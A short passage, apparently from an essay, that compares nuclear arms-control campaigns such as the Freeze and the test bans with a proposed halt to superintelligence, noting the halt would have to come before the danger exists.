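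None of these campaigns stopped a weapon before anyone had built it, but a halt to superintelligence has to come before it exists, while the danger is still a forecast. The Freeze would have left both superpowers with enough warheads to deter each other, so neither would have had to trust the other with its survival. The world survived the 33 years between the two test bans, and historians can't say how much of that was luck.
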